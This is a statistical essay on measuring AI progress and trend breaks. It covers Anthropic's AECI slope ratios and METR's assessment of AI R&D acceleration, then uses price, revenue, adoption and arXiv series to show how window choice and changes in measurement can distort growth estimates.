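A horizon in hours is easier to interpret than an index in arbitrary points because hours of skilled work have a meaning outside the test. An employer can use METR's doubling time to estimate when models will complete day-long software tasks, without deciding whether each doubling is an equal gain in capability. But the estimate applies only to work that resembles METR's tasks, which are cleaner and better specified than most real work.

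## What a developer's internal data show

The public index doesn't show whether progress sped up again after late 2025, because it covers only models that outsiders can test, and few of those have set records since then. Anthropic also has unpublished benchmarks and scores for its unreleased models. During 2026 it used these data to track a slope ratio for its own models, and METR re-estimated that ratio after eleven weeks of access to the company's records.

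### The AECI and its two-piece fit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, introduced the measurement in April. Anthropic needed the measurement for a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automating AI research dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic describes roughly as two years of progress in one.

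More researchers or more computing power can also speed up progress, so only acceleration that comes from AI counts. Anthropic therefore treats the slope ratio as a first check, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up. This is nearly right, but AI could be offsetting a slowdown with another cause.

The April version of the AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch index, drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so an AECI score is not comparable with a public ECI score.

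To find the trend, Anthropic takes each model's best score across its settings and keeps only the Claude models that beat every earlier one. It then splits the series at one model and fits a line to each part. Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the bend from the data, but Anthropic tried splitting at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview. Two of those splits gave the following slopes, in AECI points a year.

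| Split at | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio | Models on the later line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 2 |

These are the two ends of the range Anthropic reported. With the later split, the line joins two models announced 61 days apart, so a one-point error in either score changes the slope by six points a year.

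Mythos Preview's score was also the least certain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a score that behaves like an average, the results of such refits vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. The error bars, which Anthropic already called quite large, should therefore probably be about twice as wide.

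Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a trend break when it arrives. This is a sensible check for anyone who repeats a test after each release. The company concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method.

### How one jump can produce the same ratios

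Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a single line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the error bars of the old trend.

A one-off jump at Mythos Preview could account for the April ratios without any change of pace. If progress had continued at 13.6 points a year, with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the trend line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, a line fitted to these three models would rise by 28.9 points a year. Anthropic reported 28.8, but the close match is partly luck, because the earlier slopes in the April fits were steeper. A line through Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview alone would rise by 48 points a year. In this example,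 moving the split by one model would raise the slope ratio from 2.1 to 3.6, even though the underlying pace was constant.

A longer window weakens this effect but does not remove it. By the formula for level jumps given earlier, a jump of J points adds up to 1.5J/W to the slope in a window of W years. A jump of 5.8 points can therefore add up to 8.7 points a year to the slope in a one-year window. That would raise the fitted slope from 13.6 to 22.3, a slope ratio of 1.6, even if the pace of progress had not changed.

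A larger model is a plausible reason for a jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Such a step would bring future capabilities forward, but Anthropic could not keep repeating it at the same rate. Todd considers this explanation more likely than AI having made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Opus 4.7, which belongs to the smaller Opus class, landed close to the old trend line, which fits this explanation.

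But Opus 4.7 came too soon to settle the matter. If the pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out, Opus 4.7 would have been only 2.6 points above the old line ten weeks later. The reading of 1.0 is not precise enough to distinguish such a doubling from no change. It is stronger evidence against a doubling that began with Opus 4.5 in November, which would have put Opus 4.7 about 5.3 points above the line. Mythos Preview can't have contributed much to Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's staff only gained wide access to an early version on 24 February. The slope ratio also doesn't include Opus 4.7, because it scored below Mythos Preview.

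### The ratio as more models arrived

Later models made the ratio less dependent on Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

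METR then made its own estimate, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys and the company's analyses of AI's contribution, and it interviewed about 15 staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR reported that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

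| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the split |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure differs from the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR added new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

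These models matter more than the small change in the ratio suggests. Mythos Preview falls almost exactly in the middle of a window from October 2025 to October 2026, where a jump distorts the slope most. A 5.8-point jump alone would give a ratio of about 1.6, or about 1.5 if the lines before and after October 2025 were required to meet. Both values are inside METR's interval, so the ratio alone does not rule out a jump followed by a return to the old pace.

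The two explanations predict different scores for the newest models. If there was a single jump and the pace then stayed the same, the scores would remain about six points above the old trend line. If progress continued at 1.9 times the old pace, they would be about 12 points above it by October 2026. thezvi observes that one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos using only the public models, but not once the unreleased models are included. The evidence for a lasting change in slope therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders cannot test.

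A fair comparison also needs the same kind of date for every model. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of their training, two months before they would have come out. Twelve months of progress would then appear to take ten, making the later slope 20% too steep.

Public data give some support for the break. In a response to METR posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the public ECI scores by developer and found that Anthropic's own frontier became about twice as steep in late 2025. nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data are sparse and noisy, but anyone can check them. The evidence for a second acceleration in the overall frontier is weak, which is consistent with this finding because Anthropic was behind OpenAI for much of the earlier period and could speed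 up without setting overall records.

METR concluded more broadly that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects the judgement of most of the staff who worked on the assessment, though some disagreement remained among them. METR considered a large acceleration surprising because progress usually gets harder as easy improvements run out, and much of it depends on computing power.

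### What could bias the estimate

The slope ratio depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, for instance, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.5. More recent data cannot correct this error, because the baseline period is over.

The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. AI developers can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do less clearly defined work. Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons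 predicted. This makes it risky to assume that the ratio for benchmark scores also applies to everyday research. It doesn't show that Anthropic's acceleration isn't real, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic.

METR also lists reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment, and a single slope since October 2025 would average over such a rise. AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. Automating more research tasks could accelerate progress further.

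There are still too few hard benchmarks for the newest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a separate METR analysis of public models published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In a slope ratio, the scores most informative about the current pace may therefore also be the least certain.

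Readers cannot weigh most of these possibilities themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

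METR's independence makes this somewhat easier to accept. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's conclusions were also less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own reports, and it found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

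### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A slope ratio measures how much the pace of progress changed, but not why. In April, Anthropic attributed the change to human research. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they had received little help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence. It did not publish the details because it considered them research-sensitive, but it shared more of them with external reviewers.

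Anthropic also pointed out that the measurement is backward-looking, because any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in its successors. Employees had reported several cases in which Mythos Preview seemed to have made a major research contribution by itself. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

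By November, METR had concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Infobae gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which leaves improvements in methods, data and the speed of research. It also thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since then. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

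Productivity surveys point in the same direction but are a poor measure of the size of the effect. In the April survey, technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. In October, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model put the figure at about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The October and Mythos 5 figures came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

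In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of surveys. It found that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

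Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the fourfold figure could mean. One natural reading is that AI helps Anthropic as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work per actual hour would help without AI. That would be an enormous effect, and a worker who feels four times as fast on particular tasks may mean something much smaller.

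Even accurate productivity figures would not directly show how much AI speeds up progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a much larger effect, with a fourfold gain speeding up progress about 1.75 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain would speed it up 1.6 times on Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times on Greenblatt's. Because these estimates differ so much, the surveys cannot show whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

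Records of the work itself avoid some problems with self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output under every economic model he tried. The calculation assumes that the code's quality and wordiness stayed the same, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. It also measures researchers' output, which isn't the same as progress in capabilities. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

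nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the whole change. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024, but a very similar one in late 2025. The same training method may simply have begun to pay off later at Anthropic. In that case, the ratio of about 2 would reflect a single improvement that reached two companies at different times, and coding agents would not be needed to explain it.

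This is a serious alternative because it explains why each company had one acceleration of about the same size, while the overall frontier did not speed up twice. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. But matching slopes do not establish a common cause, and METR had seen internal data on reinforcement learning when it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that could decide between the two accounts.

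Future data could help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic was only catching up in reinforcement learning, its slope should stay near the new level or decline as the gains run out. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the slope should keep rising, and OpenAI's should rise again too. There were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which favours the second explanation, and METR warned that it might be giving these signs too little weight. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

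### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's threshold requires AI to cause the acceleration, so a slope ratio of 2 is not enough. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.72 to a starting pace of 1, for a speedup of 1.7. A second method divides the actual pace by the pace without AI's share, which is 1.18, and gives a speedup of 1.6. With the same 80% share, the total pace would have to reach 2.3 times the old one by the first method, or 2.7 times by the second, before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. Both figures are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, but above its central estimate.

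The speedup would be larger if measured against research without any AI, because researchers were already using AI in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy gives doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration, so a smaller speedup could also qualify. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

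ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement on METR's assessment by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

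## What adoption, revenue and price series show

Prices, revenue and user numbers come from the market, so they could in principle confirm an acceleration that appears in benchmark scores. But a reworded survey question or a change in which company is largest can also change the measured trend in these series, and the choice of window matters at least as much as it does for benchmarks.

### A price trend that reverses with the window

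Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how fast the price of using AI models is falling, from 21,024 posted prices between February 2024 and August 2026. Following each model's own price misses most of the decline, because improvements usually arrive as a better model at the old price. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks and fitted an equation to the prices in each window:

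ln(price) = α + β · capability + δ(month) + noise

Here β is the extra price of a more capable model, and the monthly change in δ is the change in price at constant capability. Each rolling window contributes only the change between its last two months, and Zhu sums these changes to form the index.

This gives the price per token, the short piece of text that providers charge for. Zhu calculated the price per task by multiplying each token price by the number of tokens the model used to complete a benchmark task. The two prices can diverge because reasoning models use far more tokens. Zhu had only one measurement of token use per model, so the per-task series misses any later gains in efficiency.

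The per-task data begin in April 2025, which gives 17 monthly readings up to August 2026. A seven-month window leaves 12 points in the finished index, and a 13-month window leaves six. Zhu chose seven months because he had decided in advance to use the longest window that left the two series at least 12 points in common.

With a seven-month window, the token price fell by 0.51 per year on the log scale, while the price per task rose by 0.47 per year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 1.39. With a 13-month window, the price per task fell faster than the token price. Zhu reported this reversal but did not treat it as evidence, because so few points remained. The seven-month index starts in September 2025 and the 13-month index in March 2026, so the reversal could come from the missing half-year as well as from the window length.

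Zhu claimed only that the two rates differed, because the interval for the per-task rate included zero. The gap was 0.98 per year (0.02 to 1.95). A gap can be estimated more precisely than either rate because both series use the same posted prices, so some of the noise cancels. But the interval barely excluded zero, and two simpler calculations that ignored the shared prices gave intervals that included it. The gap also changed sign with the 13-month window, so it was no more robust to the choice of window than the per-task rate. Setting a rule in advance prevents an analyst from picking the window that gives a preferred answer, but the answer can still depend on the window.

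Zhu withdrew the per-task result in a November 2026 revision. The per-task rate still changes sign, from 0.79 per year in one direction at seven months to 0.48 in the other at 13 months, and every interval includes zero.

The revised token price depends on the window too. Negative values in the table are price rises.

| Window | Period covered | Monthly changes | Fall per year, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
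| 7 months | July 2024 to July 2026 | 24 | 0.31 (−0.18 to 0.80) |
| 13 months | January 2025 to July 2026 | 18 | 0.50 (0.11 to 0.87) |
| 25 months | January 2026 to July 2026 | 6 | −0.06 (−0.48 to 0.33) |

Only the 13-month window, which Zhu uses for the main result, gives an interval that excludes zero. A rate of 0.50 means prices fall by 39% a year.

The estimated fall in prices also depends on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that link older and newer models gave different results for models with the same estimated capability but different release years, possibly because some models had trained on the questions. In the first version, leaving out these six hardly changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998) but slowed the fall in prices by 0.49 per year, because the price equation uses the distances between models, which did change. The forum critic's objection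 to the Epoch index, that equal distances on it need not be equal gains in capability, therefore applies to quality-adjusted prices too.

### Breaks caused by a change in measurement

The first version of the price index ended in August 2026 and showed token prices falling by 0.73 per year. Ending it one month earlier lowers the rate to 0.50, so August alone contributed a fall of about a third. Zhu had taken the earlier prices from archived web pages and most of the August prices from live ones. Of the 295 listings in July, only nine also appeared in August. Among the 203 models with a price in both months under any listing, the median price change was zero. The apparent fall probably came from the change in source, and the revised index leaves out August.

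The US Census Bureau caused a similar jump when it broadened its question on firms' use of AI in November 2025. The reported share rose from about 10% to 18%, a jump of 0.59 on the log scale. By the formula for level jumps, this can add up to 0.88 per year to the slope in a one-year window, enough to make the share seem to double about every nine months even if no additional firms had started using AI.

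Unlike most breaks, this one has a known date, so an analyst can fit a single growth rate with a step in November 2025. Because the step can take any height, however, the growth estimate then depends only on the slope within each part of the window, not on the difference between early and late readings. If the step falls in the middle, the sum of squared distances in the standard-error formula drops to a quarter of its former value and the standard error doubles. Asking some firms both questions for a few months would measure the step directly. Without that overlap, the estimated step would also include any real growth that occurred at the moment of the change.

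### Combined revenue can accelerate without any company speeding up

Suppose one company triples its revenue every year, and a much smaller one multiplies its revenue by ten.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower company | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Faster company | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Combined | 110 | 400 | 1,900 | 12,700 |
| Combined growth over the year | – | 3.6 times | 4.75 times | 6.7 times |

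Neither company's growth rate changes, but combined growth speeds up every year as the faster company gains weight. The combined growth rate is the average of the two rates weighted by revenue. If the faster company has a share s of the total and the growth rates are g₁ and g₂, the combined rate rises each year by

s(1 − s) · (g₂ − g₁)²

The changing mix raises the combined rate fastest when the companies are equal in size. Here g₁ is 1.10 and g₂ is 2.30, so the changing mix can raise the combined rate by at most 0.36 per year over one year.

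Todd gives similar figures for the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8 times in the first months of 2026. He estimates that OpenAI usually grows three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, and he attributes the rising combined growth rate to Anthropic's increasing share of the total.

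The example fits the 2025 figure almost exactly, but the actual acceleration was stronger. Todd's figures correspond to growth rates of 1.16, 1.55 and 2.08. The increases of 0.38 and 0.53 both exceed the maximum of 0.36. In the example, combined growth is 3.6 times in the first year and an annualised 5.9 times in the first three months of the third year. Measured in growth rates, that is about half the acceleration Todd reports. If OpenAI grew closer to four times a year, the changing mix would explain even less of the acceleration.

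Some of the rest came from Anthropic itself. According to Todd, its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. He doubts this can last, because there isn't enough computing power. Three growth figures, one of them based on a few months, can't show whether Anthropic's long-run rate has changed.

The companies' separate growth rates would show a trend break better than their combined revenue. Todd asks whether Anthropic, once it has most of the revenue, will keep growing about tenfold a year or fall back toward OpenAI's rate because it can no longer take market share. If it keeps growing that fast, combined growth would settle at a faster pace than before. If it falls back, a rolling window would show combined growth accelerating and then slowing.

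### Shares near a ceiling

An adoption share of 18% that doubled every year would pass 100% in two and a half years, so analysts often fit a logistic curve instead of an exponential:

p(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when the share p reaches half the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential at first, but the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − p/K), which shrinks as p rises. The table shows what an exponential fit over a short window would give if K is 100% and r stays at 1 per year.

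| Share | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 9 months |
| 25% | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 50% | 0.50 | 17 months |
| 75% | 0.25 | 33 months |
| 90% | 0.10 | 83 months |

The last two doubling times only restate the slope, since a share of 75% cannot double. An analyst watching these estimates would report a severe slowdown, even though r never changed.

Plotting ln(p ÷ (K − p)) instead of ln p turns the logistic curve into a straight line with slope r, so a trend break is a lasting change in r. Zhu converted benchmark scores the same way, because equal gaps in capability produce smaller and smaller gaps in score near the maximum. The conversion is undefined at 0% and 100%, so Zhu moved 89 such scores inward by a tenth of a percentage point.

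Converting the data magnifies errors near the ceiling. A survey error of one percentage point moves the converted value by 0.04 when the share is 50%, but by 0.21 when it is 95%. Late readings should therefore get less weight than in a simple least-squares fit.

The ceiling is usually unknown and hard to estimate from early data, because curves with very different ceilings look alike while the share is small. A wrong guess can create a false slowdown. If adoption will stop at 50% of firms and the analyst assumes 100%, the fitted slope falls from 0.89r when the share is 10% to 0.33r when it is 40%. A broader survey question may also raise the ceiling, since more kinds of use count as adoption. The step correction for the Census series would then remove the jump in level but not the effect on later growth.

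### What a dense series can show

A series with many points and little noise allows much firmer conclusions. Contaldi (2026) analysed monthly submissions to arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. From January 2010 to November 2022, submissions grew by 9.0% a year with a residual scatter of 0.049, about a seventh of the scatter assumed earlier for time horizons. With 155 monthly points, the standard-error formula gives a margin of only about 0.2 percentage points on that rate if the errors are independent.

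The next table applies the formula to a change in growth rate. It shows how much data an analyst would need after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the old growth rate and the scatter are known and the errors are independent.

| Change of pace | arXiv submissions (12 points a year, scatter 0.049) | Time horizons (7 points a year, scatter 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| From 9% to 16% growth a year | 20 months | 7.5 years |
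| From a seven-month to a four-month doubling time | 3 to 4 months | 15 months |

Even with the dense series, detecting a change from 9% to 16% takes more than a year and a half, because the change is small compared with the monthly noise. The series' advantage is that this is still soon enough to be useful. Time horizons can show a break within 15 months only because the change in the example is 14 times as large.

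With many data points, an analyst can also remove predictable variation before testing for a break. Contaldi gave each calendar month its own offset and adjusted for the number of weekdays, which ranges from 20 to 23. He estimates that a month with 23 weekdays brings about 13% more submissions than one with 20, a bigger difference than a normal year's growth. The monthly offsets alone use 11 parameters, nearly as many as there are models in most AI series.

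When Contaldi allowed one break after the pandemic, the fit placed it at the turn of 2022–23, with growth of about 16% a year afterward. Adding the break lowered the BIC by 83, compared with 3.4 for the bend in the Epoch index, which was fitted to 17 records. The plausible dates ran from October 2022 to February 2023, so it would have been easy to attribute the break to ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022.

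But when Contaldi allowed a second break, the earlier one moved to mid-2022, before ChatGPT and outside that range. He concluded that this earlier break could not be separated from the recovery after the pandemic. Even with about 200 data points, an interval for a break date is therefore reliable only if the model has the right number of breaks.

The second break fell between December 2025 and February 2026, and including it lowered the BIC by a further 41. Contaldi could run checks on this result that would hardly be possible with a dozen model scores. Neighbouring residuals had a correlation of 0.21, so he repeated the calculation treating the 201 months as about 131 independent ones, and the BIC still improved by 25. Leaving out the record month of September 2026 reduced the improvement from 41 to 20, or from 25 to 12 with the allowance for correlation. Adding a third break anywhere between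 January 2023 and November 2025 made the BIC worse by at least 4.

The choice of window also made little difference. For fits starting anywhere from 2005 to 2015, submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 28% to 34% above the pre-ChatGPT trend. He left out October 2026 because the month was incomplete and because arXiv had introduced a limit of two new submissions per person per month, which could have created another artificial break.

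Between January 2022 and November 2025, papers listed under computer science grew by 24% a year and all others by 8%, which is close to the archive's historical rate. Contaldi therefore attributes the faster growth of those years to computer science. The field's rising share of submissions does not explain the faster growth on its own, because at these two rates the changing mix would add at most about half a percentage point to combined growth each year.

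The later break came from outside computer science, where submissions from December 2025 to September 2026 were 17% above their trend. The main AI categories showed no break in 2026. Mathematics submissions in September 2026 were more than double those of a year earlier. Contaldi links the change to the release, a few months before, of AI models that can carry out long research tasks by themselves. The data are much stronger evidence that submissions sped up than that these models were the cause. Submission records do not show which papers researchers produced with AI, and another change affecting theoretical fields at the same time could have produced a similar pattern.

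### Selecting series by how well they fit

A collection of growth estimates can mislead if analysts keep only the series that fit well. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fitted exponentials to 298 AI-related series and kept the 158 that met four conditions. The fit had to explain at least half the variance (R² ≥ 0.50), the doubling time and both ends of its interval had to be positive, and the interval had to be narrower than twice the doubling time. The paper shows 12 of these series, including the following five.

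| Series | Doubling time in months | Points | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model scoring above 60% on a knowledge test (halving time) | 3.3 (2.5 to 5.1) | 5 | 2022 to 2024 |
| Private investment in AI robotics | 9.5 (6.1 to 21.9) | 7 | 2018 to 2024 |
| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 (7.9 to 20.1) | 6 | 2019 to 2024 |
| Private investment in AI | 27.1 (23.0 to 32.9) | 12 | 2013 to 2024 |
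| AI patents granted | 30.4 (26.7 to 35.3) | 14 | 2010 to 2023 |

The conditions exclude every series that shrank and most that were flat or erratic. The 12 estimates therefore show that some AI measures grew very quickly, but not how fast AI measures grow in general.

The limit on the interval's width also biases the remaining growth estimates upward. If the estimated growth rate is g ± m, the doubling time's interval is narrow enough only when m is less than 0.62g. In a long series, this requires a slope at least 3.2 standard errors above zero. A series whose true growth is exactly at that limit passes only when noise makes its growth look faster, which happens half the time. The growth estimates that pass are then about 25% too high on average.

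A good fit is also weak evidence that the growth rate stayed constant. The invented trend-break series at the start doubles every period for the first half and quadruples every period after that, so its growth rate doubles halfway through. A single exponential still fits the whole series with an R² of 0.98, which would easily meet the paper's conditions, and a table of doubling times would show only one growth rate.

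## Whether recent-window rates forecast better

A high R² shows only that a curve fits data the analyst already has. A harder test is to pick a past date, fit a curve to the data available then, predict the later readings and measure the errors. Repeating this from several dates shows which curve would have forecast best. The usual summary is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses the most weight.

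The test is fair only if the forecast uses no information from the period it predicts. For example, METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 cannot count as a forecast of GPT-5's horizon, because the estimate already includes GPT-5.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability and the WeirdML index. The mathematics index combines question-by-question results from several benchmarks and adjusts for each question's difficulty. Epoch AI compared eight curves, where y is the measure and t is time in years.

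| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the others | constant within each group |
| Line with a possible break | one or two lines, chosen by BIC | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
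| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

The horizons were already on a log scale, so the single line represents ordinary exponential growth in task length, and the exponential curve represents a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

The first forecasts started from January 2024 for METR's time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit. Epoch AI then added one observation at a time, refitted every curve and calculated the prediction errors for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use six months as the main forecast horizon.

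Epoch AI scored the four versions of the data described earlier. For the frontier records and the mainline releases, it averaged the errors both by release and by day, so that busy periods would not dominate. With the two daily series, this gave six comparisons for each measure. To check whether a few points decided the winner, it repeated each comparison, each time leaving out one observation or one block of 10% of the days. A curve joined the group of best performers if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these repeats. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

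On the ECI, METR's time horizons and mathematics, the results favoured acceleration over a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best across the three measures, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving roughly two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

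On WeirdML, the single line did best. The benchmark gives models no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on, so progress there may really have been steady. But its early record is short, which makes this weak evidence. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, and progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

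### What the ranking can show

The ranking is good evidence that the pace of progress on these three measures has not been constant since 2023, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast better at the time. The top-ranked curve depends on treating reasoning models as a separate group, and no such model was public in June 2024, when the ECI test begins. Epoch AI also chose its candidate curves after the change had happened.

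Epoch AI also did not compare windows of different lengths, because every fit used all the data up to its date. The curves with a separate line for reasoning models come closest to a recent-window fit. Once enough reasoning models exist, the forecast for them depends only on that line, much as if the window had started with the first reasoning model.

There are also few independent tests, because the ECI and METR series contain only three or four non-overlapping six-month periods between the first forecasts and April 2026. Six months is also a short time for telling growth rates apart. After six months, the logarithm of the horizon is only 0.45 higher with a four-month doubling time than with a seven-month one, which is not much more than the scatter of 0.35 assumed earlier for a single model. After a year the gap is 0.89, but the series contain even fewer non-overlapping years.

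A ranking is little help in forecasting the distant future, as Jonas Moss's forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* illustrates. Moss modelled task difficulty and AI ability together and compared four shapes for the growth of ability. All four fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different dates for reaching a horizon of one month of human work.

| Shape of growth in ability | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
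|---|---|---|
| Line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never reached | – |

Moss ranked the shapes by leave-one-out error, which tests each omitted result against a fit to all the others, including later ones. This measures how well a shape describes the past more than how well it forecasts. Moss also warns that the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exact.

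In a comment, Korenblit also fit a line with one break, which fell in early 2024. To get the best predictions from combining this line with a straight one, Korenblit gave the broken line 64% of the weight, but called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

### A year of METR forecasts

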